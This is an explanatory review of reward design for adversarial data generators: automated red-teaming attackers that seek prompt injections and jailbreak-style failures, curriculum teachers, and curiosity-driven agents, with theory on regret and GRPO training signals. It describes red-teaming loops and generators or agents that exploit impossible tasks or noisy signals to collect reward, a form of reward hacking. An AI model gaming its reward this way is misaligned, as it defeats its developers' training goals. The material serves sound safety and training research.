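# Rewarding adversarial data generators for model failure or for learning progress

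## The two objectives and how they rank the same examples

Adversarial data generation trains a machine-learning model on examples written to make it fail. A person may write the examples, but in recent work a second model usually does. Chatbot developers use the method in safety training. An attacking model writes requests or documents that draw out harmful behaviour, and the chatbot learns to withstand them. Related methods generate obstacle courses for simulated robots and mathematics problems for language models. Here the writer is called the generator (elsewhere the attacker, teacher or proposer), and the model being trained is called the learner (elsewhere the defender, student or solver).

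A generator that is itself trained needs a reward, a number that measures how good each example was. The simplest reward is higher the more often the learner fails on an example. The alternative is higher the more the generator's examples improve the learner. The two can rank the same examples differently, because an example that causes many failures may not help fix any of them. Three problems recur in research on both rewards: the generator may end up repeating a few kinds of example, produce examples the learner can't learn from, or miss some kinds of failure.

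### The training loop

In each round of training, the generator writes an example and the learner responds to it, usually several times, because a language model draws its answers partly at random and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A judge then scores every response. For programming tasks, the judge can be a program that runs the code; in safety training, it is often another language model that labels responses as safe or unsafe. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to adjust both models so that each tends to produce more outputs like those that earned high rewards. The next round starts with the updated models. Some systems don't update both models from the start. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) first train only the attacker, then alternate between updating the attacker and the defender.

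A large working example is GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI built to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page, email or file to divert an AI agent from its user's task. In the loop described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker tries out drafts against a defending model and then submits one final attack. Automatic checks reject the attack, with a reward of zero, if it breaks the rules on what a realistic adversary could alter. Otherwise the defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if its valid attack makes the defender fail, and the defender earns one if it resists and still finishes the original task. The checks act as a gate, a filter that decides which examples may enter training and is separate from the reward for the examples that pass.

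The definition of "failure" needs to cover refusing harmless requests (over-refusal) as well as giving unsafe answers. A chatbot that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, but it would be useless. In the safety-training method from *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the defender therefore loses reward for both errors. The core of the game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the defender loses and can earn reward by provoking a needless refusal.

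Let p be the learner's success rate on an example, the share of attempts on which it responds properly. The failure reward is then

failure reward = 1 − p.

If the learner succeeds on three attempts out of ten, the generator earns 0.7. Papers on attacks often report this failure rate as an attack success rate, the percentage of adversarial attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. It measures the learner's performance before it trains on the example, so it doesn't reflect any effect of that training.

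### Three quantities that go by the name of learning progress

Researchers use "learning progress" for at least three different quantities, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

One way to measure learning progress is by change over time on the same kind of task. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studies language-model agents that choose their own practice goals. It defines progress on a goal as the probability of success after further practice minus the probability now. The future probability is unknown when the agent chooses a goal, so *MAGELLAN* follows most earlier work and instead uses the current probability minus the probability some episodes ago. It takes the absolute value of this difference, so the agent also practices goals on which it is getting worse. The measure shows that success on a goal has changed but doesn't identify the cause, since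 practice on one goal can change performance on another.

Measured gain ties the improvement to particular examples. Its basic form appears in Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), *Reinforcement Teaching*, where part of the teacher's reward is the student's performance after an update minus its performance before. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, turn this into a reward for writing mathematics problems. Their teacher writes a set of 64 problems, and a copy of the student trains on the set for ten steps. The trained copy and the unchanged student then attempt a sample of hard problems that the teacher never sees. The set earns

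measured gain = accuracy after training on the set − accuracy before.

Short training runs are noisy, so the procedure trains four copies and averages their gains. Every problem in the set receives the same reward, so a worthless problem in a good set gets as much as a useful one.

The measured gain also depends on which examples are used to measure it. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, distinguish improvement on the example just trained on, a fresh example of the same task, a chosen target task, and a task drawn at random from the whole curriculum. Training on an example almost always improves performance on that example, but performance elsewhere can decline at the same time. Improvement on the target task is closest to what the developer wants, but it is a noisy measure, and early in training the task may be too hard for good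 preparatory examples to produce any visible improvement. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a study of tutoring models, whether a learning-gain reward favours teaching a student over simply telling them the answer similarly depends on how the experimenters measure learning.

Cost is the other obstacle. Graves and colleagues call it usually "computationally undesirable or even impossible" to measure the effect of a training example on the final objective, and turn to substitutes. The best known substitute today is the learnability score,

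learnability score = p(1 − p).

The score p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate, is zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds and reaches its maximum, 0.25, when the learner succeeds half the time. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) interpret p as the chance that the learner has a successful experience to learn from, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. The score is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which measures how inconsistent the learner is. Both interpretations make the score a sensible forecast of learning, but it doesn't measure learning itself. It is calculated from the current learner alone, without training the learner and comparing its performance before and after.

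The forecast p(1 − p) assumes that the learner could master every task completely. It is a special case of p(p\* − p), which Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) derived in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Here p\* is the best success rate that any setting of the learner's parameters could reach on the task, and the short formula sets it to 1. The derivation covers simple settings where practice on one task does not affect any other. *CompassPlay* (2026) raises a different objection, that tasks with equal success rates can exercise different skills and so differ in training value. The method estimates this value without a trial training run by comparing the direction in which a task would push the learner's parameters with the direction that would improve the learner's performance on a set of reference tasks.

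The names of these rewards can be misleading. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "learnability reward" for 1 − p, set to zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds, which makes it a truncated failure reward. Sundaram and colleagues use a "learnability" teacher with the same formula as a comparison, so its results are evidence about truncated failure rewards and only indirectly about p(1 − p).

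### An invented example with five families

Suppose a chatbot faces five families of adversarial example. All the numbers here are invented. For each family, the table gives the chatbot's failure rate on held-out tests before and after the same small training update on examples of that family. Family A contains attacks the chatbot has already learned to resist. Family B is a kind of deception that often works but that the chatbot quickly learns to recognise. Family C contains ambiguous requests, on which the judge's labels follow no consistent rule. Family D is a rare and severe failure that training shifts only slowly. Family E is a real weakness, but the generator has never written an example of it.

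| Family | Failure before | Failure after | Failure reward, 1 − p | Learnability score, p(1 − p) | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mastered | 2% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B, fixable | 60% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 40 points |
| C, ambiguous | 95% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| D, severe and slow to fix | 100% | 98% | 1.00 | 0 | 2 points |
| E, never generated | unknown | unknown | none | none | none |

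The failure reward ranks the families D, C, B, A. It rightly puts the severe failure first, but it gives the ambiguous requests almost the same value and ranks them above B, the family that one update would largely repair. The problem gets worse in the next round. Once the chatbot has trained on B, the reward for an example from B drops from 0.60 to 0.20, while an example from C still receives 0.95. Because the reward falls only where training works, it usefully moves the generator away from weaknesses the chatbot has overcome, but it also lets the generator collect high rewards from C indefinitely.

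The learnability score ranks the families B, C, A, D. This puts the most useful family first, with C now far below it. C still outranks A because the score assumes that p\* equals 1. If 5% is the best anyone could do on C, the original formula of Tzannetos and colleagues gives 0.05 × (0.05 − 0.05), which is zero. But a developer who knew p\* for every family would already know which ones were ambiguous.

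No such correction changes the result for D. The chatbot never succeeds on it, so p is zero and the product is zero whatever the value of p\*. This makes sense for a learner that trains only by reinforcing its own successful attempts, because it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. The two-point gain in D would have to come from another source, such as a demonstration of the right response. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) shows that such help can be enough, so a success rate of zero is poor evidence that a problem is unlearnable. It started with a corpus of 2,000 problems, isolated 147 that a model had failed in all 64 attempts, and supplied partial solutions from a stronger model. Training on 128 of these problems matched or beat training on the full corpus, on average over nine benchmarks.

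With exact success rates, the truncated reward in *Absolute Zero* ranks the families C, B, A, D. This is arguably the worst order for training, because the ambiguous family comes first and the severe one last. When success rates are estimated, the order depends on the number of attempts per example. With eight attempts, the chatbot fails all eight on a C example about two times in three, and the example then earns nothing. The average reward is therefore about 0.29 for C, compared with 0.58 for B. With 21 or more attempts, C ranks above B. Estimating the success rate more accurately would thus make this reward worse at avoiding ambiguous examples.

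Measured gain ranks B first and D second, with A and C tied at zero. It is the only one of these measures that separates C from D for the right reason, which is that training helps with D but not with C. But the table makes it look more reliable than it is by using exact numbers. If the true failure rate on D after the update is 98%, a test of 100 attempts will show 100 failures about 13% of the time, and the generator will receive no reward for a real improvement. Measured gain also doesn't account for severity unless the developer gives severe failures extra weight in the tests. And if the tests contain no cases like D, D's measured gain is necessarily zero.

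Family E has no value under any of the rewards. Each of them scores examples that exist, and here there are none.

### Unlearnable examples, narrowing and coverage

Family C consists of unlearnable examples, on which further training brings no improvement because they are impossible, ambiguous, mislabelled or far too hard. An example that is far too hard may become learnable as the learner improves. Such examples occur in practice. Wallace and colleagues report that label noise, ambiguity or noise in the reward sometimes prevents any model from reaching a perfect score on their robustness evaluations. Rutherford and colleagues note that in simulated environments, rewarding a level designer for the agent's poor results often leads to unsolvable levels. Researchers in that field commonly use regret instead, which is the gap between the best achievable result on a task and the learner's result.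 However, *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) points out that high-regret levels may not be conducive to learning either.

Narrowing is the generator's drift towards a few repeated kinds of example, which Bullwinkel and colleagues report in their own attackers. Yu and colleagues measure it by sorting attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories by 10 attack styles and computing the entropy of the generator's output over the 120 cells. Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. They divide it by the logarithm of 120 to get a score between 0, when every attack falls in one cell, and 1, when all cells receive equal shares. A generator that divided its attacks evenly among five cells would score about 0.34. They count a score below a chosen threshold, with most attacks in a few cells, as collapse. *Attacker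 Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) instead measures how much of the untrained attacker's diversity remains after training.

Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of failure that the generated examples reach, which is different from evenness. A generator that put 95% of its attacks in one cell and scattered the rest over the other 119 would reach every cell but score only 0.09 on the entropy measure, and the learner would train almost entirely on one kind of attack. Coverage also depends on which kinds of failure someone has listed, so a generator could spread its attacks evenly over all 120 cells and still miss family E, if E matched no category that the grid's designers had thought of.

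### Auditing and training

The best ranking depends on what the developer wants from the generator. In auditing, the developer wants to learn what the model does wrong, perhaps to delay a release or add an external safeguard. In training, the developer wants a better model, so a failure matters only for what the model learns from it. One generator can serve both purposes. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks both to train and to test GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. For one of the tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation.

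For an auditor of the invented chatbot, D is the most valuable discovery in the table, whether or not any update can repair it. The failure reward ranks the examples in nearly the right order for this purpose. Its main faults are that reports from C would waste the reviewers' time and that the hundredth example of D would get the same reward as the first, though the developer would learn almost nothing new from it. Measured gain would serve the auditor badly because it ranks B far above D and would give no reward for a severe failure that training could not yet reduce.

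## What theory says each objective rewards

Under the failure reward, the generator and the learner play a zero-sum game over U(π, θ), the score that learner π gets on task θ. Training pushes the generator towards the task with the lowest score, and training against that generator pushes the learner towards the behaviour whose lowest score is as high as possible. Decision theorists call the learner's criterion the maximin rule. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald and compares it with other rules for choosing when nobody knows how likely each situation is. The paper studies generators that build training environments for simulated agents, but the analysis applies to any kind of example.

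### The worst case and impossible tasks

An impossible task keeps earning the generator a failure reward however long the learner trains, like the ambiguous family C in the previous section's invented example. For instance, a generator that builds mazes can earn the maximum reward every time by sealing off the goal.

Impossible tasks can also distort what the learner does on possible ones. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, a learner must commit to one of two strategies before it knows which of two tasks it will face. The last two columns below show each strategy's worst score and worst regret. Regret is the gap between a strategy's score and the best score available on the same task.

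| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Strategy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin selects strategy A because its worst score is 0 and B's is −1. The learner gives up 100 points on a task it could have solved to avoid losing one point on a task that neither strategy can solve.

Even so, the worst case is often what matters in security. Suppose a chatbot always resists 999 of 1,000 kinds of attack and always fails on the last one. Its average failure rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who can try all 1,000 is certain to succeed. Against persistent attackers, the relevant number is the highest failure rate over all the attacks they could use, and the failure reward trains the generator to find the attack with that rate.

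### Subtracting the best achievable score

Regret keeps the worst-case aim and removes the incentive to propose impossible tasks. It is

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ),

where π′ ranges over everything the learner could have done. On a sealed maze both terms are equally low, so the regret is zero. The minimax-regret rule selects the behaviour whose largest regret is as small as possible, which in the table is strategy B.

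Dennis and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, any strategy that minimises its worst regret succeeds on every task where success is possible. First, every success must score higher than every failure, and the gap between the two classes must be wider than the spread of scores within either. Second, a single strategy must exist that succeeds on every solvable task. That strategy can only lose points within a class, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. A strategy that fails a solvable task has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't have the smallest worst regret.

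Maximising the average score can favour a risky strategy over one that guarantees success. Dennis and colleagues construct a case with five tasks in which one strategy guarantees success and averages 75 points, while five riskier strategies average 80 each. Changing how often each task occurs doesn't help, because at least one of the riskier strategies will still average 80 or more.

Regret depends on the best achievable score, which developers rarely know. Dennis and colleagues propose PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which estimates regret using a second learner. The generator builds a task and both learners attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the second learner's best score minus the first learner's average. The generator and the second learner receive this number as reward, and the first learner receives its negative. The generator gets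 no reward for an impossible task, because both learners do equally badly on it. If quicker solutions score higher, the generator gets the most reward for the easiest task that the first learner still fails, because the second learner scores higher on easier tasks. Experiments are needed to show how well such estimates work.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. If training reaches one, and the generator and the second learner together make the best possible reply to the first, then the first learner is guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case regret possible. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates this result as an ability to solve every solvable task. Without perfect coordination, the first learner is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the second on every task, which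 means little if the second learner performs poorly.

Training may also never reach an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues consider convergence unlikely when both players are neural networks, and they prove it for a modified game where the generator chooses among a fixed list of tasks and adapts much faster than the learner. The two then reach a point at which neither can gain much from a small change, which is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. The proof covers regret and the failure reward because both set the generator directly against the learner, but it doesn't cover the learnability score p(1 − p), under which the generator sometimes gains when the learner improves.

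For a task that the learner either passes or fails, regret is p\* − p, the best achievable success rate minus the current one. In the invented example, using regret lowers the reward for the ambiguous family C from 0.95 to zero and leaves D at 1.00 and B at 0.60. If every example has a perfect response, p\* is always 1 and regret equals the failure reward. So if a gate rejects impossible and ambiguous examples with few mistakes, rewarding a generator for failures gives it the same incentives as rewarding it for regret.

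### Regret that training cannot reduce

Subtracting the best achievable score works only if one learner can reach that score on every task at once. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this is impossible, using two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end of the bar in one maze and at the right end in the other, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. It scores 1 for reaching the correct end and −1 for reaching the wrong one. An agent that knew the maze would score 1, but an agent that has to guess averages 0, so its regret is 1 on both mazes and training can't reduce it.

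If the generator can also propose ordinary mazes, which the agent could learn to solve, it still gets more reward from the T-mazes. An ordinary maze gives the agent a reward of at most 0.9, so regret on it can never exceed 0.9. At equilibrium the generator proposes each T-maze half the time and never proposes an ordinary maze, so the agent gets no practice on the tasks where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The minimax-regret guarantee still holds because no task has a regret above 1, but an agent can satisfy it while failing every ordinary maze.

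In one of their experiments, an agent has to pull the one correct lever out of 64. In some tasks it can see which lever is correct and in others it must guess, and the guessing tasks carry ten times the reward. A generator that selected tasks by their exact regret trained the agent almost entirely on guessing. The agent performed at chance on the guessing tasks, as any agent must, but it also failed when the correct lever was visible. Better estimates of regret would not have helped, because the generator already had the exact values.

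Beukman and colleagues address stagnation by repeating the game in stages. After the first game settles, they freeze the agent's behaviour in every situation the chosen tasks can produce, remove those tasks, and start a new game on the rest. They prove that each stage keeps the original guarantee and never increases the worst regret among the remaining tasks. They say stagnation has rarely been a problem in earlier benchmarks, and that they designed their own experiments to produce it. In many environments one agent can do well on every task, and rough estimates of regret happen to hide the problem.

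Chatbots are likely to face the T-maze problem, because the same request can come from a harmless user or a malicious one. If the judge scores each case by the user's real purpose, a perfect response exists for each user, but no chatbot can give both responses to identical text. The regret on family C therefore depends on the comparison the developer uses. It is zero if the developer compares the chatbot with the best that one model could do on the whole family. If the developer instead compares it with the best response to each example separately, regret stays high permanently, and the generator is again rewarded for examples from C.

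### When a failure carries no training signal

These game-theoretic results describe where training would end if the learner could improve on whatever the generator proposed. Whether it can improve depends on how its parameters change after a failure.

Many language models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same prompt. The learner makes G attempts and a judge gives each a 1 or a 0. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score of the group, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all G attempts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0 and the prompt doesn't change the model. The same happens if all of them succeed. For independent attempts with success rate p,

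probability of no signal = p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With G = 16 and p = 0.01, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.99^16, or about 0.85. The generator's reward for such a prompt is 0.99, but the learner learns nothing from it about 85% of the time. Other success rates give the following values.

| Success rate p | Failure reward | No signal, G = 8 | No signal, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
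| 0.01 | 0.99 | 92% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.003% |

Silent groups are common even without an adversarial generator. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model's success rates over 64 attempts at each. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal in groups of eight, and 32% in groups of 16. For 11.2% of the problems, all 64 attempts had the same outcome. Bay and Yearick count these problems as silent at any group size, which is probably too pessimistic, since a model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.

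As the success rate falls, the learner thus needs more attempts to get a signal, until the signal disappears. At p = 0.01, it needs about seven groups of 16 on average, or some 108 attempts, to produce one group with mixed results. A variant called DAPO automatically discards groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail and draws replacements. In a small simulation by Bay and Yearick, DAPO improved fastest of three methods on the hardest problems, but it drew 3.5 times as many samples.

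The size of the update in a mixed group also depends on the split between successes and failures. Bay and Yearick prove that under standard GRPO it is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of successes in a group of G, so one success in 16 gives an update about half as strong as an even split. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Without that division, the factor is k(G − k)/G², and one success in 16 gives an update less than a quarter as strong as an even split. Aphale and Liu (2026) show in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that this second factor averages p(1 − p) × (G − 1)/G over many groups, which is the learnability score multiplied by a constant. The score is therefore a good guide to how strongly an example will move a learner trained without the division, though a strong update may still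 fail to improve performance elsewhere.

Aphale and Liu also show that a learner can drift to success rates where most groups are silent, which for groups of eight means p below 0.083. After long training on worked solutions, one of their coding models fell from a success rate of 0.085 early in reinforcement learning to 0.020 by step 200. At that rate the formula gives 85% silent groups, and the model never regained its early performance. A generator rewarded for failures also pushes p down, because its reward rises as p approaches 0.

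When the learner's success rate on a problem is exactly zero, more attempts can't help, but a different method can. Bay and Yearick mention a method that scores each response against a fixed standard instead of the group average, so even a group of failures produces an update. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the learner the opening of a reference solution and lets it finish, which raises the success rate enough to make many problems that previously produced no update useful.

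The most direct change is to show the learner a correct answer. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected reinforcement-learning update for a prompt shrinks towards zero as the rewards of the model's responses become more alike, whether those rewards are high or low. In their controlled experiments, the learner failed to make reasonable progress on such inputs even when given the exact expected update, which has no sampling error. Supervised training on the correct labels quickly reached the maximum reward on the same inputs. For a simplified linear model, they prove that reinforcement learning needs time of at least order 1/s², where s is the standard deviation of the reward, while supervised training needs at most order ln(1/s). If s is 0.01, these bounds are 10,000 and about 4.6, ignoring constants.

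A one-parameter model explains the difference. A number z sets the probability p of the correct answer through the logistic curve. Reinforcement learning maximizes p, whose slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). Supervised training maximizes ln p, whose slope is 1 − p. When p is close to zero, the first slope is also close to zero, while the second is close to its maximum of 1. So in this model, the learnability score predicts the size of the update in reinforcement learning, where the learner has to find the answer itself, and the failure reward predicts it in supervised training, where the learner is shown the answer. Preference training, which makes a better response more likely relative to a worse one, can also work at p = 0 if someone supplies the better response.

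So the objection that rewarding failure produces examples too hard to learn from applies mainly to learners that train only on their own attempts. In much of safety training, the correct response is easy to supply, since a developer can write a refusal to a plainly harmful request. It is harder to demonstrate how an agent should ignore a planted instruction and still complete a long task, but even then a few demonstrations may help a lot. On a reading-comprehension dataset, Razin and colleagues trained a model with supervision on 1% of the labelled inputs, for 40% of the usual number of steps. Reinforcement learning afterwards reached 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training.

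Ambiguous and mislabelled examples, by contrast, remain harmful under supervised training. A mislabelled example produces a large update in the wrong direction, and contradictory labels produce updates that oppose each other. This objection to the failure reward therefore holds however the learner trains.

### Learning progress and coverage

A generator rewarded for learning progress gains nothing by continuing to propose examples that never improve the learner, but it may still miss relevant kinds of failure. None of the rewards discussed so far includes a term for variety. If each kind of example has a fixed reward at a given moment, a generator maximizes its average reward by producing only the kind with the highest reward. Monette and colleagues add an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for spreading its choices. The optimal generator then gives each kind a share proportional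 to exp(reward/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. With failure rewards from the invented example and α = 0.1, the generator would devote 62% of its output to D, 37% to the ambiguous C and 1% to B. The bonus increases variety, but the generator still favors kinds with higher rewards, even where the reward is flawed.

Without a bonus, the generator switches families only when the reward for the current one falls. Learning progress does fall as the learner improves. Suppose the tests weight all families equally and each update on B removes two-thirds of the learner's remaining failures on B. The failure rate goes from 60% to 20%, then to 6.7%, 2.2% and 0.7%, for gains of 40, 13.3, 4.4 and 1.5 points. A generator that always picks the largest immediate gain chooses B three times and then D, which offers 2 points. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes this as the ideal course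 of a curriculum, with the teacher staying on a task until the learning curve flattens. The narrowing is temporary if the list of families is short. But if the generator can keep inventing variants of B worth more than 2 points each, it never chooses D.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, identify three conditions under which it is optimal to choose the task with the largest expected immediate progress: all tasks matter equally, practice on one does not affect performance on the others, and practice now does not change how much the learner can gain later. If tasks differ in importance, each task's progress can simply be multiplied by its importance. In the invented example, D would need more than 20 times the weight of B to rank first. The second condition rarely holds when one neural network does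 every task. The third fails whenever one skill is a step towards another, because practising a task that yields little immediate progress may make later tasks learnable.

Looking further ahead would solve the third problem. Gains over successive rounds add up to final performance minus initial performance, so a generator that maximised their total over a whole run would maximise the final test result. This is also why Lewandowski and colleagues can add learning progress to a reward for reaching a target quickly without changing which teaching strategy is best. But planning over whole runs takes a lot of computation, because the generator needs data from many complete runs of the learner to identify which strategies work.

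Most methods save effort by estimating future progress from recent progress, which creates a further gap in coverage. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that past progress gives no basis for choosing among tasks on which the learner has made none yet. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes what happens with two tasks when the second depends on the first. Both show zero progress at the start, so the method divides practice equally and wastes half of it on a task the learner can't begin. Later, the method can keep assigning practice to the first task after the learner has mastered it, because performance there still fluctuates slightly while the second task shows no change. Developers usually add some random exploration for this reason, but exploration can uncover a neglected kind of failure only if the generator can produce it.

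The choice of tests also limits coverage. If only one of 1,000 held-out cases belongs to D, repairing D completely raises the average by 0.1 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point about training for the best average. In its example, a mouse searches mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that learns to run to the corner does as well as one that learns to find cheese, except in the rare mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, those rare mazes make up at most a fraction ε of training, and training stops within ε of the best possible average. Then the mouse that runs to the corner can count as successfully trained. A learner within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret can't have this fault, because a single maze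 with the cheese elsewhere would be enough to raise its worst-case regret too far. If this learner can see the whole maze, its score stays within ε of the best possible under any mixture of mazes.

The experiments support the theory within limits. They varied the share of revealing tasks from 0.001% to 10% in three simulated environments. With random sampling, agents in two of the environments pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, every regret-based generator kept agents from pursuing the wrong goal when 1% of the mazes were revealing. Some failed when revealing mazes were rarer, because a generator that selects from random samples can't repeat a maze it has never drawn.

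The choice between average and worst case is separate from the choice between failure and progress. A developer could reward the generator for improving the learner's worst family instead of its average. In the invented example, only work on D would earn a reward at first, because D fails 100% of the time. If each update on D removes two points, D's failure rate falls to 94% after three updates. The worst family is then C, at a permanent 95%, and no further update earns a reward, although B still fails 60% of the time. Regret stagnation can therefore also occur when the reward is based on learning progress. The staged remedy of Beukman and colleagues suggests setting C aside and measuring the worst case over the remaining families. But someone would have to decide that C cannot improve, and a series of zero gains doesn't establish that, because it can also come from a family like D that improves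 too slowly for the tests to detect.

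## Experiments on curiosity in robots and people

Researchers on artificial curiosity encountered the problem of family C, examples that keep producing failures but teach nothing, long before anyone trained chatbots on attacks. A curious agent is both generator and learner, because it chooses its own experience and is rewarded for what it finds. The earliest designs rewarded the agent's prediction error, which works like a failure reward. Later designs reward the decline of that error, a form of learning progress.

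### From error to falling error

Jürgen Schmidhuber published both ideas in 1991. His agents contained a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after an action. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) rewarded the agent for actions whose results the model predicted badly. As the model learned, its errors would shrink, the reward would fall, and the agent would turn to something else.

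His second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), identified the flaw in rewarding prediction errors. If part of the environment is random, the errors there never shrink, so the agent keeps collecting rewards where its model can't improve. The new design added a second network, which estimated how reliable the model's predictions were in each situation. After every experience, the agent updated both networks and received the change in estimated reliability as its reward.

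Schmidhuber tested this in an artificial world of 100 states that reacted to the agent partly at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. He did not report a comparison with his earlier error reward, so the experiment shows that choosing experience by progress helps, but not how much of the gain came from dropping the error reward. He also thought the principle could be used to select training examples "for any kind of learning system".

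### Tracking progress region by region

When a robot can do several things, it matters which of its prediction errors are compared. Suppose it stops trying to grip an object, which it predicts poorly, and starts looking at a blank wall. Its error drops at once, though it has learned nothing. A reward for any drop in error would teach the robot to keep switching from hard activities to easy ones.

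Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, solved this by comparing errors only within the same kind of situation. Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works out the kinds for itself:

1. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers: its sensor readings, the action it took and the readings that followed.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds too many (about 250), the algorithm splits it in two. It considers cuts along every sensor and action dimension and keeps the one that makes the outcomes within each half most alike.
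3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. After a split, both halves inherit the list.
4. The algorithm averages roughly the last 25 errors in a region and compares the result with the same average 15 predictions earlier.
5. The robot considers a set of possible actions, finds the region each one falls in, and takes the action whose region shows the largest recent decrease in error. A fixed share of the time it acts at random instead, which brings new data to neglected regions.

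The quantity in the fourth step is

progress in a region = average error 15 predictions ago − average error now.

The first test simulated a wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy after each action, and it controlled the toy by the pitch of the sounds it made. At some pitches the toy moved at random, so the distance was unpredictable. At others the toy jumped to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. At the rest the toy stood still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove, which was harder to predict but learnable. The robot tried everything for about 250 actions, then concentrated on the easy pitches, and later moved to the harder ones. It rarely used the pitches that made the toy move at random.

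Oudeyer and colleagues compared this progress-seeking robot with one that sought the largest expected error and one that acted at random, testing all three on the harder pitches. The random robot was ahead for about the first 3,000 actions, because a third of its actions happened to use those pitches while the progress-seeking robot was still practising the easy ones. The progress-seeking robot then overtook it. Over 100 runs, the progress-seeking robot reached its final level about 2.6 times sooner than the random robot, and its final error was slightly lower. The error-seeking robot spent its time on situations where it learned nothing useful. The early deficit matters when training is short, since the random robot would have done better in a run that stopped at 2,000 actions.

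The better known experiment used a real robot, a Sony AIBO, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg and crouch to bite. It could sense whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something in front of it was swinging. It had no built-in knowledge that biting works only when aimed at the right toy.

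In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began with random actions. After a period of only looking around, it bit in all directions, then swung its leg without aiming at anything. Next it moved its gaze around one of the objects, so that the object went in and out of view. It then started biting the toy it could bite, and finally learned to hit the other toy while looking at it. Nobody had programmed this order, which roughly follows the number of settings each action has, with two for looking, three for biting and four for hitting.

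Each run on the real robot took most of a day, so the team built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The full sequence, from looking to unaimed and then aimed actions, appeared in 34% of the simulated runs. Every run included a period of repeated successful biting, but only 78% included one of repeated successful hitting. Seeking learning progress therefore did not reliably lead to mastery of both skills, even with only two toys to explore.

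### The noisy television

The standard example of Schmidhuber's flaw is a television that shows random static. An agent rewarded for prediction error will never stop watching it, because the next image is always unpredictable. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes this as reward hacking, since the agent maximises its reward without learning anything of value.

Not every environment contains such a trap. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. Although the agents never saw the game's score, one version of the agent outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In a maze of nine rooms, agents rewarded only for reaching the last room never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and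 colleagues saw no noisy-television effect in the games and had to build an environment to produce it.

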